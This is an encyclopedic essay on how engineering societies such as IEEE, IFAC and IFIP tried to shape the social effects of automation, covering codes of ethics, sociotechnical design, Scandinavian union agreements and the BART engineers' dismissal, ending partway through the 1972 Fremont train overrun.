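# Engineering Societies and the Social Effects of Automation: What Their Committees, Codes and Reviews Changed

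## What an engineering society can and cannot do

An engineering society is an organization of engineers or scientists that publishes journals, runs conferences and sets norms for its field. Two older American societies merged in 1963 to form the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is the main American-based society of computer scientists. National societies also belong to world federations, such as the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) for control engineering and the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) for computing.

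Since the 1960s some members of engineering societies have wanted their societies to influence what automation does to workers, users and the public. They have set up committees, written codes of ethics, defended engineers who lost their jobs, issued standards and advised lawmakers. Since 2020 the organisers of machine learning conferences have also reviewed papers on ethical grounds. Societies have little power over their members or the companies that employ them, which limits what these efforts can achieve.

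### Membership and licensing

Several other kinds of body also deal with engineers, and they have powers that a society lacks.

| Body | Whom it covers | What it can do to them |
|---|---|---|
| Professional society | People who choose to join | Expel them, or refuse to publish their work |
| Licensing board | Everyone whose work legally requires a licence | Take away the right to practise |
| Trade union | Employees in workplaces it has organised | Bargain for them and call a strike |
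| Regulator | Companies and products under a particular law | Fine a company, or order a product off the market |

An engineer expelled from a society loses a journal subscription and a membership to list on a CV, but can keep working. A state can revoke an engineer's licence to practise. After walkways in the atrium of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency collapsed in July 1981 and killed 114 people, Missouri brought a case against the structural engineers it held responsible, and they lost their licences.

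Most American engineers have no licence to lose. Elden, in *IEEE's Engineers and Technologists Need Their Own Professional Society*, reprints part of an article on the subject by Paul Spinden, the lawyer who led the Missouri case. Every state requires a licence to practise engineering, but by Spinden's figures around 80% of engineers never seek one. They can work without one because every state exempts at least one of five groups: engineers working under a licensed engineer who takes responsibility, employees of public utilities, federal employees, state employees, and the in-house engineers of manufacturers and other firms. Engineers call the last of these the industrial exemption. As many as 90% of engineers work for large manufacturing businesses, so it covers most of the profession in states that recognise it. Spinden points out that no state exempts doctors or lawyers just for working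 for a corporation. Nearly all programmers write software without a licence.

A union would have more force than an engineering society. Stephen Unger, a Columbia University computer scientist who campaigned inside IEEE for decades, agreed, and in *Review of Engineers for Change* (Unger, 2013) he called a union the most powerful defence an ethical engineer could have. But few engineers ever joined one, and Unger knew of only one engineering union still going, at Boeing. He also argued that ethical trouble in engineering comes mostly from managers who press engineers to cut corners, whereas in medicine and law it comes mainly from practitioners who misbehave. If he is right, a society's power to punish its own members targets the wrong people, because the society cannot punish the company that applied the pressure.

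### The means a society has

An engineering society's cheapest tool is the committee, made up of volunteers who meet, organise conference sessions and write reports. A committee can put a subject on the society's agenda, but it usually has little money and cannot speak for the whole society without the board's consent.

A code of ethics is a written statement of what members owe the public, their employers and one another. Societies enforce their codes, when they do, through member discipline. Someone complains about a member, and a panel hears the complaint and can at most recommend expulsion. Ethical support is help for an engineer whose employer has punished him or her for following the code. It can mean advice, an investigation, publicity or an amicus brief, which is a legal argument that someone outside a lawsuit submits to the court. In the 1970s, IEEE submitted one in the case of three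 engineers whom BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, had dismissed. Support is harder for a society to give than discipline, because it may set the society against a company that employs hundreds of its members and some of its officers, rather than against one member.

Societies can also influence people who never joined. They write technical standards, which are voluntary until a law, a contract or a large buyer requires them. A manufacturer then has to comply whether or not its engineers are members. Societies also control what is published in their journals and presented at their conferences. A rejected paper hurts a researcher whose next job depends on publishing far more than a lapsed membership does, but this control doesn't affect an engineer in a factory who publishes nothing. Finally, societies advise governments through testimony and reports, but the effect depends on whether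 officials take the advice.

### The 1912 code and the quarrel over membership

The American Institute of Electrical Engineers (AIEE), one of the two societies that later merged into IEEE, took up the idea of a code of ethics early. In May 1906 its president, Schuyler Skaats Wheeler, gave an address in Milwaukee on "Engineering Honor", and a committee published a draft code the following year. Elden, a retired engineer who had served on IEEE's ethics bodies, lists the draft's headings in *Challenges IEEE Faced Supporting Ethical Behavior and Professionalism*, a memoir for the Engineering and Technology History Wiki. The draft began with general principles, then covered the engineer's relations to the employer or client, the records of the work, the public, other engineers and the standards of the profession. The 1907 convention passed the draft to the board of directors, which did not adopt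 a code until 1912.

A newspaper report from that March, *Electrical Engineers' Code of Principles*, lists the six men who compiled the final text. Two were independent consulting engineers and one was an army signals officer. The other three held company posts. Charles Steinmetz was consulting engineer at General Electric, Henry Stott ran the power supply of New York's Interborough Rapid Transit company, and Wheeler was president of Crocker-Wheeler, which made electric motors.

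Engineering codes before the 1970s were acceptable to employers. Lockhart (1987), in *Engineers as social activists*, notes that they stressed duties to clients, employers and other engineers, and asked only for "due regard" for the public's life and health. In 1974 the Engineers' Council for Professional Development, an umbrella group, went further and told engineers to hold the public's safety, health and welfare paramount.

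Two months after the board adopted the 1912 code, the AIEE changed its constitution to add a grade of membership and a special route by which existing members could move up to Member and Fellow. Elden describes this as a business takeover in which managers, chiefly from the electric and telephone utilities, wanted full membership to steer the institute and got it by suing in a New York court.

The institute's own notices put the parties the other way round. According to *Suit against the Institute* (1913), three electrical engineers who opposed the new rules, Louis Duncan, Francis Crocker and Michael Pupin, sued the institute and its board. They asked the court to stop further transfers and declare those already made illegal. Two months later the institute reported in its *Proceedings* that they had lost, at least on the injunction (*Injunction denied*, 1913). Elden is probably right that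 managers gained from the change, but the two camps were not simply professionals and businessmen, since Crocker had co-founded Crocker-Wheeler with the Wheeler who started the movement for a code.

### Layton's explanation, and a difficulty with it

The historian Edwin Layton's *The Revolt of the Engineers* (1971) places quarrels of this kind in a general account that mainly covers the first decades of the twentieth century. Eda Kranakis's memorial essay for the Society for the History of Technology, *Edwin T. Layton, Jr*, describes the book as a general framework for understanding engineers and their institutional loyalties. Those loyalties conflict because engineers, as experts, want independence and some say in how others use their work, but as employees they get ahead by becoming managers. In the United States, the managers stayed in the societies and often ran them.

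Reformers tried to turn the societies towards public service. Layton devotes a chapter each to Morris Cooke, who fought the influence of the utilities among mechanical engineers, and Herbert Hoover, who led a federation of engineering societies before he became US president. The movement faded in the 1920s. Mannikkö (1997), in *Brothers Professionally and Socially*, sums up Layton's verdict on the engineers of that decade as "sterile status seeking".

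*Organizing Engineering Work* (Meiksins and Smith, 1993) reports that American engineering societies never limited membership to people with particular degrees and traditionally opposed mandatory licensing. Every attempt to build something more like the medical profession failed, partly because the engineer-businessmen inside the societies feared that a stricter profession would shut managers out and make engineering labour more expensive. The same leaders told engineers who were considering unions that joining one was unprofessional.

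Kline (2008), in *From Progressivism to Engineering Studies*, reports that later work on class, gender and politics has revised and extended Layton's reading. The rest of Meiksins and Smith's article raises a more specific difficulty for that reading by comparing the United States with Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and Japan. Engineers did not gain exclusive control over who may practise in any of the six countries. In Britain they had little access to management and leaned towards unions, so managers' votes can hardly be the main reason they lacked that control there. In Japan engineers joined company-wide unions and their professional associations had little influence. Meiksins and Smith trace the common pattern to the engineer's place in the firm, dependent on the employer while directing the shop floor.

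The two explanations are compatible for the American case, for which Meiksins and Smith cite Layton. If business members were the obstacle, a society could free itself by changing who may join or hold office. That would not be enough if the obstacle is that engineers depend on their employers, because even in a society with no managers, members could lose their jobs for speaking up. The comparison of six countries gives more support to the second view, though the sample is small and Meiksins and Smith did not set out to test Layton's argument.

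### The revival of the 1960s

The quarrel returned between about 1964 and 1974. Unger, who took part, remembered three causes: the Vietnam War and Cold War weapons, pollution and nuclear power, and the many cases in which managers overrode engineers' judgement on safety, usually to save money in the short term. The historian Carroll Pursell, reviewing Matthew Wisnioski's history of the period, also saw more ordinary concerns. Military demand had enlarged the profession and brought engineers into large bureaucratic companies, and many worried about the quality and security of their jobs and felt that the public undervalued them.

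This led to groups such as the Committee for Social Responsibility in Engineering, which within a few years turned into IEEE's Committee on Social Implications of Technology (CSIT). In 1982 CSIT became a full society within IEEE, the Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT).

The dissidents, always a minority, held engineers and their employers responsible for the harm that technology did. According to Wisnioski's *Engineers for Change* (2012), the profession's leaders answered that technology was a rapidly accelerating force whose bad effects came from its own nature, and that society's institutions were not equipped to handle it. Experts whom they called "sociotechnologists" would help society adjust. On that view, no particular engineer or company had to behave differently. Wisnioski argues that the exchange helped form today's common belief that technological change drives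 history. That may have been the dissidents' largest influence, though they did not intend it.

### Activity, rules and practice

People who describe a society's achievements tend to conflate its activity, changes in its own rules, and changes in practice, each of which needs separate evidence. Activity is what members do within the society, such as meetings, reports, prizes and conference sessions. One example is the student essay contest that Unger described in 2013 as the only visible work of IEEE's ethics committee he knew of. A change in the society's rules is a new code, bylaw or review procedure, such as the codes of 1912 and 1974. A change in practice is a change in what employers or researchers do, or in products or laws, as when a company reinstates an engineer or a legislature passes a statute.

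A society can be active for decades without changing practice, and its publications are the activity most easily mistaken for such a change. The Committee for Social Responsibility in Engineering began publishing a magazine called *SPARK* in 1971. According to *Engineering, Social Justice, and Peace*, the magazine's editors criticised the ties between engineering and the military and urged engineers to put their skills to other uses. Counting the engineers who left military work over the next few years would not show the magazine's influence. Many would have left without it, because aerospace and defence companies were laying off engineers by the thousand as the Apollo programme wound down and spending on the Vietnam War fell.

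The magazine's back issues show what its editors published, but they don't show that it led engineers to resign. Evidence for that would be engineers saying at the time that the magazine had moved them to resign, or a higher rate of leaving among readers than among colleagues at the same companies. Even a higher rate would be weak evidence, because people already thinking of leaving are more likely to subscribe.

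Laws and company policies that follow a society's campaign might also have come about without it. The best evidence of the society's influence is usually a record from whoever made the decision, such as a judge's opinion, a legislator's report or a company memorandum, that cites the society's work as a reason. Participants' memories are weaker evidence. Unger and Elden, for example, both fought for ethical support inside IEEE and lost, so they have reason to make IEEE's abandonment of it look like sabotage.

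A code may do some good that nobody can count, because an engineer who remembers it and quietly refuses to approve a bad design leaves no public record. A standard is easier to check, because one can look up whether a law or a contract requires it.

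## The international committees on automation and work: IFAC and IFIP from the 1970s

At IFAC's first world congress, in Moscow in 1960, the conference chair asked what the overall goal of automation was. Harold Chestnut, IFAC's first president, told the same meeting that automatic control could raise living standards and relieve people of drudgery. Stapleton, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Control Challenges for Social Systems Milestone Survey*, trace IFAC's interest in social questions back to these two speeches. IFAC set up its first body for the subject, a Committee on Social Effects of Automation, in 1971.

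The committee was founded to make all control engineers aware of the social effects of their work, involve a smaller group in analysing those effects more thoroughly, and provide information about new developments. *IFAC 2002 Milestone Report for the area "Social Impact of Automation"* (Mårtensson and Černetič, 2002) takes these aims from a 1978 account by two early members. All three concern what engineers know, and none committed IFAC to changing a factory, a contract or a law.

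IFAC did not give its committees any power to do so either. Under the current guidelines, which IFAC (2025) issued in October, a technical committee meets at least once a year, sponsors at least one conference every three years and helps to review papers for the World Congress. Its chair picks the members, who are all volunteers, and submits a report each February. The report form has headings for members, meetings, conferences, articles and plans. A chair could describe a change in a factory under "achievements", but no heading is specifically for such changes. IFAC's Technical Board can also close a committee. The committee on developing countries closed in 2010, and other committees took over most of its subjects.

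### Designing jobs and machines together

In its early years the committee concentrated on "humanising work", a 1970s phrase for redesigning monotonous or closely supervised jobs to give workers more variety and more say. In the autumn of 1977 it held a five-day workshop of case studies in Enschede, in the Netherlands, where John Rijnsdorp, one of the committee's leading members, was a professor. The theme was how renewing a company's organisation can improve its jobs. Rijnsdorp edited the proceedings, *Case studies in automation related to humanization of work* (1979).

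The subject reached a much larger audience in 1981, at the World Congress in Kyoto. Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Tibor Vámos and S. Aida gave a plenary lecture there on adapting automation to people, culture and society, which IFAC's journal *Automatica* reprinted in 1983. They offered a scale of degrees of assistance for deciding how far automation should go in supervisory control, where a computer runs a process and a person sets its goals and monitors it. Sheridan had published a ten-step scale of this kind with William Verplank in 1978. At the bottom the person does everything. Further up the computer suggests an action, then carries it out if the person approves, then carries it out unless the person objects in time, and at the top it acts alone. With such a scale a designer can choose a different degree of automation for each task instead of automating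 all or none of the job.

The fullest statement of the committee's method came at the 1990 congress in Tallinn. Martin, Kivinen and colleagues (1991), in *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors*, took the method's basic principle from the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for social research. Any production system has a technical side, the machines and the way work flows between them, and a social side, the relations among the people who do the work. If engineers perfect the machines first and fit the people in afterwards, the whole may work badly even though each machine works well. Designers should therefore work on both sides together, an approach called sociotechnical design.

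Martin and colleagues illustrate the problem with computers that optimise a chemical process. An experienced operator works with simple rules, such as never letting a particular temperature rise above 435 degrees, because coke would build up in the equipment. The computer recommends 439 degrees, with slightly more flow in one place and slightly less pressure in another. The combination may be safe, but the screen lists only the new settings and does not explain why they are safe together. The operator, who will be blamed if the process goes wrong, ignores the computer, and the technically superior system brings no benefit. Martin and colleagues propose simpler local controls that are slightly less than optimal but that the operator can follow.

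For a new plant they recommend a phase of preparation well ahead of the project itself, because normal deadlines leave no time for such questions. It has six steps:

1. Study a similar plant that is already running, to see what it would be possible to automate and what its operators want.
2. Find an effective way to involve the future users in the design, and persuade lower management and project staff to accept it.
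3. Decide how far to automate each function, from scheduling to emergencies.
4. Choose a work organisation that suits the technology and the people.
5. Work out what job each person would then have. If the jobs are poor, go back and change the division of tasks or the organisation.
6. Plan how to select and train people and what careers they will have.

The fifth step distinguishes the method from ordinary ergonomics, which adjusts screens and chairs to a job that someone else has defined. In sociotechnical design, a bad job is a design fault, just as an overheating pump is. Designers choose the hardware and software last. Martin and colleagues describe the process as working from the outside in, starting with how workers divide the labour among themselves.

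They also advise against giving each task to whichever performs it better, a person or a computer. Designers should look for a combination in which each makes up for the weaknesses of the other. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had explained in the same journal why automation can add to the operator's problems. Engineers automate the easy parts of a job and leave the operator with the rest, usually because nobody knew how to automate it. The operator then spends most of the day watching, loses practice, and has to take over when the work is most difficult.

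Martin and colleagues gave reasons of varying quality for keeping people in charge. They argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and from the fact that a symbol's meaning depends on its context, that a computer can never recognise an object for certain. But people can't either, and Gödel's theorem is about what can be proved in formal systems. They also thought computers were far from matching human creativity, and computers have come much closer since. Their argument from responsibility is better. If the people in a complex plant come to feel that the system is in charge, nobody will feel obliged to put things right when it fails. Improving the machine does not remove this danger and may well increase it.

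### The refinery and the switchgear factory

An oil refinery was planning a major extension to turn more of its cheap heavy oil into petrol, kerosene and light gas oil. The number of processing plants was to double, and many of them would share the same energy utilities, so a fault in one plant would spread quickly to the others. The designers concluded that the control room operators would have to cooperate closely, and they tried to design the room, the equipment and the team to support this.

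The team first made sure that two short operators, both seated, could see each other over their screens. For this reason it chose shallow keyboards and 13-inch screens instead of the more fashionable 19-inch ones. The organisation was a harder problem. The refinery had split its operators into two subteams, each with its own supervisor, and this blocked the communication that the new plants would need. The designers had to bring the subteams together through shared training and supervisors.

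Next they assigned the plants to operators. As far as possible, they gave plants that affected each other to one operator, and they seated operators close together if their plants interacted a lot. This produced a semicircle of four consoles with a fifth, for the utilities, in the middle. Some of the design team were outraged, because they thought the advanced conversion unit deserved the central place, not the "stupid utilities". The layout survived a long argument. In later operation, operators could deal with major upsets only by coordinating from behind the utilities console.

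Watching operators during a major upset also showed that they could have far too much to do in an emergency, though they had little to do on a quiet night. Martin and colleagues suggest training operators to take over some of their neighbours' tasks and giving them the displays and controls to do so.

Here the method changed a workplace, and Rijnsdorp co-wrote the original account of the project. But the account contains no measurements, such as the number or length of upsets before and after the change. A control room specialist could have done the same work even if IFAC had never set up a committee.

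The other main case, Felten & Guilleaume's works in Nordenham, Germany, had 567 employees in 1985 and made low-voltage switchgear and electric motors. Sales had stopped growing, customers wanted smaller batches and quicker delivery, and further automation did not seem a feasible way to cut labour costs. In one part of the mechanical workshop, management formed a "production island", a group of workers who together set up the machines, made the products, reordered raw materials, did routine maintenance, checked quality and planned their own work up to a week ahead. After a year and a half, the time an order took to pass through the workshop had halved and output per head had risen by 25%. The company extended the islands to the rest of the workshop and to assembly, and then to its offices.

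Those are large gains, but Martin and colleagues do not compare the island with a similar workshop that kept its old organisation, so it is hard to tell how much came from the reorganisation. They report that the workforce was proud, but give no wages and no survey of the workers. More importantly, management chose the islands because it expected them to be profitable, so neither case tests what a company would do if better jobs cost it money.

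Martin and colleagues recognized that engineers might not be free to apply the method. They argued that a person needs both knowledge and authority to carry responsibility. Most engineering schools still did not require courses on work or on the social effects of technology, so 19 years after the committee was founded, its first aim was far from met. Engineers' authority was also restricted, because they worked within limits that others set. Martin and colleagues still expected engineers to get involved, if necessary by refusing to cooperate in projects with visible bad effects, but proposed no help for those who lost their jobs by refusing.

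### Sheridan's Delphi study

The committee's members were not the only people in IFAC who studied operators. A separate working group on man-machine systems did too, and at the 1984 congress in Budapest Sheridan tried to find out how the two groups differed. He ran a Delphi study, in which experts usually answer the same questions in several rounds and see the group's answers in between. Twenty experts took part, drawn from the two groups, and the subject was how to create good working conditions in industry. Jan Forslin interpreted the results at the next congress, in Munich in 1987. Martin and colleagues reproduce the conclusions as a set of opposites, including these:

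| Topic | Human-machine specialists | Social-effects specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Development of technology | Deterministic | Interactive |
| View of the person | Partial | Holistic |
| Organisations | Mechanistic | Organic |
| How change happens | Implementation | Participation |
| Social objectives | Control | Emancipation |
| Differences between people | A nuisance | An asset |
| Preferred data | Quantitative | Qualitative |
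| Underlying psychology | Need for control | Need for less control |

The row on change matters most for workers. Change can mean implementation, where engineers design a system and then get people to use it, or participation, where the people who will use the system help decide what it will be.

The study is weak evidence about the two fields. It drew on only twenty experts, and Martin and colleagues give no scores, so a reader can't tell how far apart the groups were. The wording also favours one side, since few engineers would say they regard human variation as a nuisance. Forslin, who later introduced IFAC's first workshop on the cultural aspects of automation, was closer to the social-effects group. There was also some overlap between the groups, since Sheridan was a specialist in human-machine systems and had given the Kyoto lecture on culture and society.

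Martin and colleagues thought the disagreement was fading as the study of human-machine systems matured. They wanted to combine the approaches, with the social-effects group working on the outer layers of a design and the human-machine group on the inner ones. Mårtensson and Černetič write that part of the effort to humanise work later centred on analysing and designing human-machine systems, a field that had its own IFAC committee and a very successful conference series.

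### The fall in publications

In *Revisiting the Social Impact of Automation*, Černetič, Strmčnik and Brandt (2002) tried to measure activity in the field by searching three large citation databases, covering over 8,000 journals, for publications on automation and on its social impact. They discarded irrelevant titles by eye. Their counts cover the whole literature, of which IFAC's work was only a part.

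| Period | Publications on the social impact of automation | All publications on automation | Social impact as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1975 | 25 | 602 | 4.2% |
| 1976–1980 | 24 | 710 | 3.4% |
| 1981–1985 | 60 | 1,226 | 4.9% |
| 1986–1990 | 38 | 1,092 | 3.5% |
| 1991–1995 | 29 | 861 | 3.4% |
| 1996–2000 | 25 | 907 | 2.8% |

The number peaked in the early 1980s and was back at its starting level by the late 1990s. The databases had more than doubled in size by then, so the subject's share of their contents fell by more than half. A search of INSPEC, a database that also covers conference papers, showed the same pattern.

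Černetič and colleagues thought the fall probably did not mean less research. They offered three explanations: the field had moved on to practical applications, which researchers write up less often; newer work on subjects such as human-computer interaction no longer used the word "automation"; and many researchers had joined teams designing actual systems, so their work no longer appeared under its old heading.

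They tested none of these explanations. The vocabulary explanation is the most plausible, because publications on automation in general also fell after 1985. But the social share of those publications fell too, from 4.9% to 2.8%, which a change in the word's popularity would not by itself explain. Černetič and colleagues also found a similar pattern over time with wider search terms, such as "control systems" and "computer-based systems". That counts against the vocabulary explanation, although they do not say whether they tried "human-computer interaction". The other two explanations could be true, but they would need evidence from companies, such as design teams that had taken on the committee's researchers. A simpler possibility is that fewer people were interested. With only 24 to 60 publications in any five years, a few active groups moving to other topics would have been enough to produce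 much of the fall.

The literature was also inconclusive on the most obvious social question, whether automation reduced employment. In a 1981 paper cited by Černetič and colleagues, Rijnsdorp reported no economy-wide evidence that more automation meant fewer jobs. That same year, Peter Brödner and Martin attributed the loss of 1.7 million jobs in Germany mainly to computer-aided automation. Both papers came from people close to the committee. By the 1990s, employment made up only 7% of the topics that Černetič and colleagues found in the literature, against 28% for human factors.

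They nevertheless concluded that work on the social impact of automation had "remarkably contributed to socially more acceptable automation". Černetič chaired the IFAC committee at the time. The survey reviewed publications, which show that researchers worked out a method and discussed it for thirty years. Such a review can't show how many factories used the method, or how many of those would have reorganised anyway to deliver faster, as the switchgear factory did.

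### The committee today

The committee replaced "effects" with "impact" in its name, and from about 2005 it turned to what Mayer, in *Social impact of automation trends and issues*, calls human-centred systems engineering. This approach treats people and technology as one complex system and applies the methods of systems engineering to both. The committee continued to address work, and in 2006 it held its ninth symposium on automation based on human skill, with sessions on networked companies, education, technology management and a safe and ethical "e-society".

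The committee changed more radically in the three years before the 2023 congress. Stapleton and colleagues report that its members rewrote its purpose and renamed it Systems and Control for Societal Impact. It is now Technical Committee 9.2, one of five in IFAC's group on social systems. The others cover economics and finance, smart cities, control education, and technology, culture and international stability.

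The committee's old name presented automation as something that affected people, mostly at work, while the new one presents control engineering as a tool for improving society. IFAC's *TC9.2 Systems and Control for Societal Impact* describes the subject as applying control to public policy, public health and societal challenges. *Scope of TC9.2* lists social networks, privacy, security, liability and regulation among the topics. A longer IFAC statement keeps part of the older tradition, since it covers whether and when automation is desirable at all, and whether engineers can reverse a technological change that is already under way. But it leaves out employment and trade unions, which were both in the committee's scope in 2002.

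The committee's work is still mostly academic. According to IFAC's *Working Groups*, it aims to stimulate research and education so as to maximise the benefits of control systems and minimise their harm. Its 2026 events include a workshop on cyber-physical human systems (networked machines that work closely with people) and the 20th IFAC/IFIP workshop on integrating the systems of different enterprises.

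Stapleton and colleagues, who are officers in this part of IFAC, list ten kinds of contribution that the social committees "can make" to the rest of the federation, including regulatory frameworks, ethical frameworks and policy. They made the list by collecting 272 key phrases that the committees use to describe their own work and turning them into word clouds. This is a reasonable way to find out what the committees say they are interested in, but it doesn't show whether anyone outside them has used their contributions.

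Kopacek and Doyle-Kent's *Selected Development Trends of TECIS* describes a study of collaborative robots in Irish industry by Mary Doyle-Kent, a member of the neighbouring committee on technology and culture. These robots are meant to work beside people without a fence, and specialists in the study said that most of those in Ireland do. But users often put one company's robots in cages for safety, and some of the firms that build or install such systems are unwilling to risk leaving out the fence. Doyle-Kent concluded that legislation and perceived liability take precedence over the features of a new technology.

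### IFIP and the Vienna conference

IFIP, the federation of computing societies, took up the subject through a conference on "Human Choice and Computers", which its president, the Austrian computer scientist Heinz Zemanek, led in Vienna in April 1974. Trade unionists, social scientists and computer specialists attended, and all three groups complained that they had become mere tools of management, according to Kreps and Fletcher's *The impact of Human Choice and Computers and Technical Committee 9*.

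One of the people behind the meeting was Fred Margulies, an Austrian trade unionist who had spoken on trade unions and computers at IFIP's 1970 congress. He also worked with the IFAC group, and in the mid-1970s wrote a paper with Rijnsdorp and others on people's role in control systems, so the two federations shared people and ideas. Workers' representatives took part in the discussion in Vienna, whereas the Delphi study a decade later asked only experts about good working conditions.

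The British social scientist Enid Mumford and the American researcher Harold Sackman, who edited the Vienna proceedings, reported that the participants agreed on two principles. People should solve the problems of computer systems in ways that include community, national and especially workers' interests, and they should put human needs before technological and economic ones. This went further than anything in IFAC's founding aims.

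IFIP set up Technical Committee 9, on computers and society, two years later. It was founded to understand how computing is associated with changes in society and to influence policies and professional practice, again a bolder aim than IFAC's, which was to make engineers aware. Its first working groups, in 1977, dealt with computers and work and with social accountability. The committee's first chair, Calvin Gotlieb of the University of Toronto, told IFIP's 1980 congress that the effect of microprocessors on industrial employment was much more serious than the effect of computers on privacy.

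Sackman, who chaired the committee in the second half of the 1980s, published a ranked list of its objectives. Individual rights came first, and employment and the quality of life came second. Group and collective rights, which unions exist to defend, came seventh out of nine, a low rank for a committee that had started with trade unionists. Sackman also proposed an international code of ethics in 1988, and IFIP adopted one in 2020.

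Kreps and Fletcher compared the language of the conference proceedings over the years and found that the series came to deal less with work and more with private life and the home, as computers spread there. Academics in information systems, most with a background in the social sciences, gradually replaced the socially concerned computing engineers who had started the committee. The new members perhaps understood the subject better, but they knew fewer of the people who built the systems.

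Kreps was chairing the committee when he and Fletcher wrote this history, and Fletcher had co-chaired one of its conferences. They call the committee and its conferences the original home of critical academic thinking about computing. Another scholar, Kathy McGrath, gives this some outside support by describing the 1974 proceedings as a watershed in critical research on information systems. This is evidence of influence on other researchers, but Kreps and Fletcher do not name an employer, a union contract or a law that changed because of the committee.

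### What unions won in Scandinavia

In the same decade, unions in Norway and Sweden did obtain contracts and laws. The best-known project began in 1971, when the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union started working with the Norwegian Computing Center, a public research institute. Kristen Nygaard, who had co-invented the programming language Simula, led the research. Union members at several plants studied the planning and control systems their employers were introducing and worked out what they wanted from those systems.

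Local agreements on computer systems followed, and in 1975 the national confederations of unions and employers signed a general agreement. It required employers to inform workers' representatives about planned systems early and in plain language, and it allowed workers to elect a special shop steward for them. Norway's Work Environment Act of 1977 gave employees a legal right to be informed about and trained in the systems used to plan and control their work, and to take part in designing them. Sweden's Co-determination Act, in force from 1977, required employers to negotiate with the union before making any major change in the work.

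These were changes in practice, since they altered what an employer had to do, but they did not give workers control. Swedish researchers who worked with local unions in the late 1970s found that the right to negotiate often left a union reacting to a system that management had already designed. So from 1981 some of these researchers helped the Nordic graphic workers' unions design their own tools for laying out newspaper pages.

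The federations can have had little to do with how this began. The Norwegian project started in the year IFAC set up its committee, three years before the Vienna conference, and the national agreement came a year before IFIP set up Technical Committee 9. The Vienna conference may have encouraged the unions, but by then the Norwegians had their own results to bargain with. In their later histories, neither Kreps and Fletcher nor Černetič and colleagues claim any part in the Norwegian agreement or in either law. They were officers writing favourably about their own committees, and would hardly have left out a national law the committees had helped bring about.

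Ideas seem to have travelled mainly from Scandinavia to the international federations. In 1978 two Danish researchers, Niels Bjørn-Andersen and L. Jappe, gave a paper on computers and the demand for participation at IFAC's Helsinki congress. In 1982 IFIP's working group on computers and work held a conference in Italy on designing systems with and by their users, where Swedish researchers described their work with local unions. The federations helped make the Scandinavian experience known abroad, which may well have mattered to designers elsewhere, but this came after the agreements.

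The Scandinavian unions were in a much stronger position than any committee of volunteers. Most workers belonged to them, they could strike, and they had close ties to the labour parties that governed Norway and Sweden for much of the period. Expertise still mattered, because without it the Norwegian metalworkers would have struggled to say what they wanted from a production control system. Nygaard's group and the IFAC committee had similar ideas about workers taking part in design, but Nygaard's group worked for an organisation that could write those ideas into a contract, while the committee could only recommend them to engineers whose employers were free to ignore them.

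## The BART engineers and IEEE's court brief, 1972 to 1975

In 1974, IEEE's committee CSIT asked the institute to support the three engineers whom BART had dismissed. IEEE then had to consider how to help an engineer who lost a job by objecting to a design, a question IFAC's committee never worked out.

### Automatic trains

The planners of Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART) wanted fast, frequent trains that would draw commuters out of their cars. In November 1962 voters in three counties approved $792 million in bonds to build the system. The bonds needed 60% of the vote and got 61.2%, according to Roberts's *BART History*, an undated chronicle by a local newspaper reporter.

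An electronic system called automatic train control would set each train's speed, stop it at stations and keep it away from the train ahead. Its designers divided the track into blocks between 46 and 336 metres long and ran a weak electrical signal through the rails of each one. When a train entered a block, its wheels and axles carried the signal from one rail to the other. The equipment then registered the block as occupied and sent a lower speed command to any train coming up behind.

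The spacing depended on how fast a train could brake. The braking rate assumed in the specification was 3 miles per hour every second, but on a slippery track the actual rate could fall to 2.2. At BART's top speed of 80 miles per hour, that drop lengthens the stopping distance from about 480 metres to about 650.

BART hired a consortium of three engineering firms, Parsons Brinckerhoff, Tudor and Bechtel, to direct construction. In 1967 Westinghouse Electric won the contract for train control with a bid of $26.1 million, $3 million below the next one. The law required BART to accept the lowest bid. In *Fixing BART* (1975), published in IEEE's magazine *Spectrum*, Westinghouse's managers told staff writer Gordon Friedlander that the company had demonstrated a different design on the test track from the one it built for BART, and that the schedule left no time to build and test a complete station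 prototype of the new design.

They had also disagreed with the consortium about how much information to give the attendant who rode in each train's cab. Westinghouse asked several times for more signalling information in the cab, but the consortium thought that an attendant with more information than necessary would tend to fall back on driving by hand. The consortium's choice left the attendant in the position Bainbridge described a decade later, watching a machine and poorly prepared to take over from it.

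### What the three engineers reported

Unger's *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang* reconstructed the events in 1973 from more than 40 documents. Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, had worked in BART's maintenance section since 1966 and had spent ten months with the Westinghouse group building the train control system. From April 1969 he sent his superiors five memoranda on the system's faults. He predicted that in full operation it would fail every three and a half hours on average, stopping a train each time. At that rate, about four trains would stop during the fourteen-hour day of BART's first timetable. He also thought that neither BART nor the consortium was equipped to oversee Westinghouse's work.

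Blankenzee, a programmer analyst who joined Hjortsvang in 1971, wrote similar memoranda and got vague replies and a warning not to become a troublemaker. Bruder, an electrical engineer in the construction section, complained separately that BART and the consortium were supervising the installation and testing of the control equipment unprofessionally, and that BART's announced opening dates were unrealistic.

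Late in 1971 the three bypassed their managers and gave written material to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors. Hjortsvang told Friedlander that this was a last-ditch attempt to get management's attention, and that the worst outcome he could imagine was for Helix to go public. Helix circulated a report to the board and top management, then gave the story to the press. At a public meeting in late February 1972, a consulting engineer, Edward Burfine, presented the criticisms, and the consortium and Westinghouse defended their work. The board voted ten to two to back management.

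Management then looked for Helix's informants. The three engineers falsely denied being behind his intervention, and their denial later weakened their legal case. In early March BART told them to resign or be fired. They refused, and BART dismissed them without written reasons or a hearing. According to Hjortsvang, the general manager, B. R. Stokes, accused all three of disloyalty.

### The Fremont overrun and the changes to the trains

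BART opened its first line on 11 September 1972. On 2 October, a two-car train entered the terminal station at Fremont too fast, ran through the sand barrier at the end of the platform and stopped on a dirt slope. The crash hurt a few passengers, none of them seriously.

The cause was a failed crystal oscillator, a small component that produces a steady electrical frequency. Its failure gave the train the wrong speed command. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Bay Area Rapid Transit Case*, Unger instead writes that a short-circuited transistor made the train speed up when it should have slowed down. The crystal explanation is better supported, since Friedlander and Roberts both give it and BART responded by fitting a second crystal.

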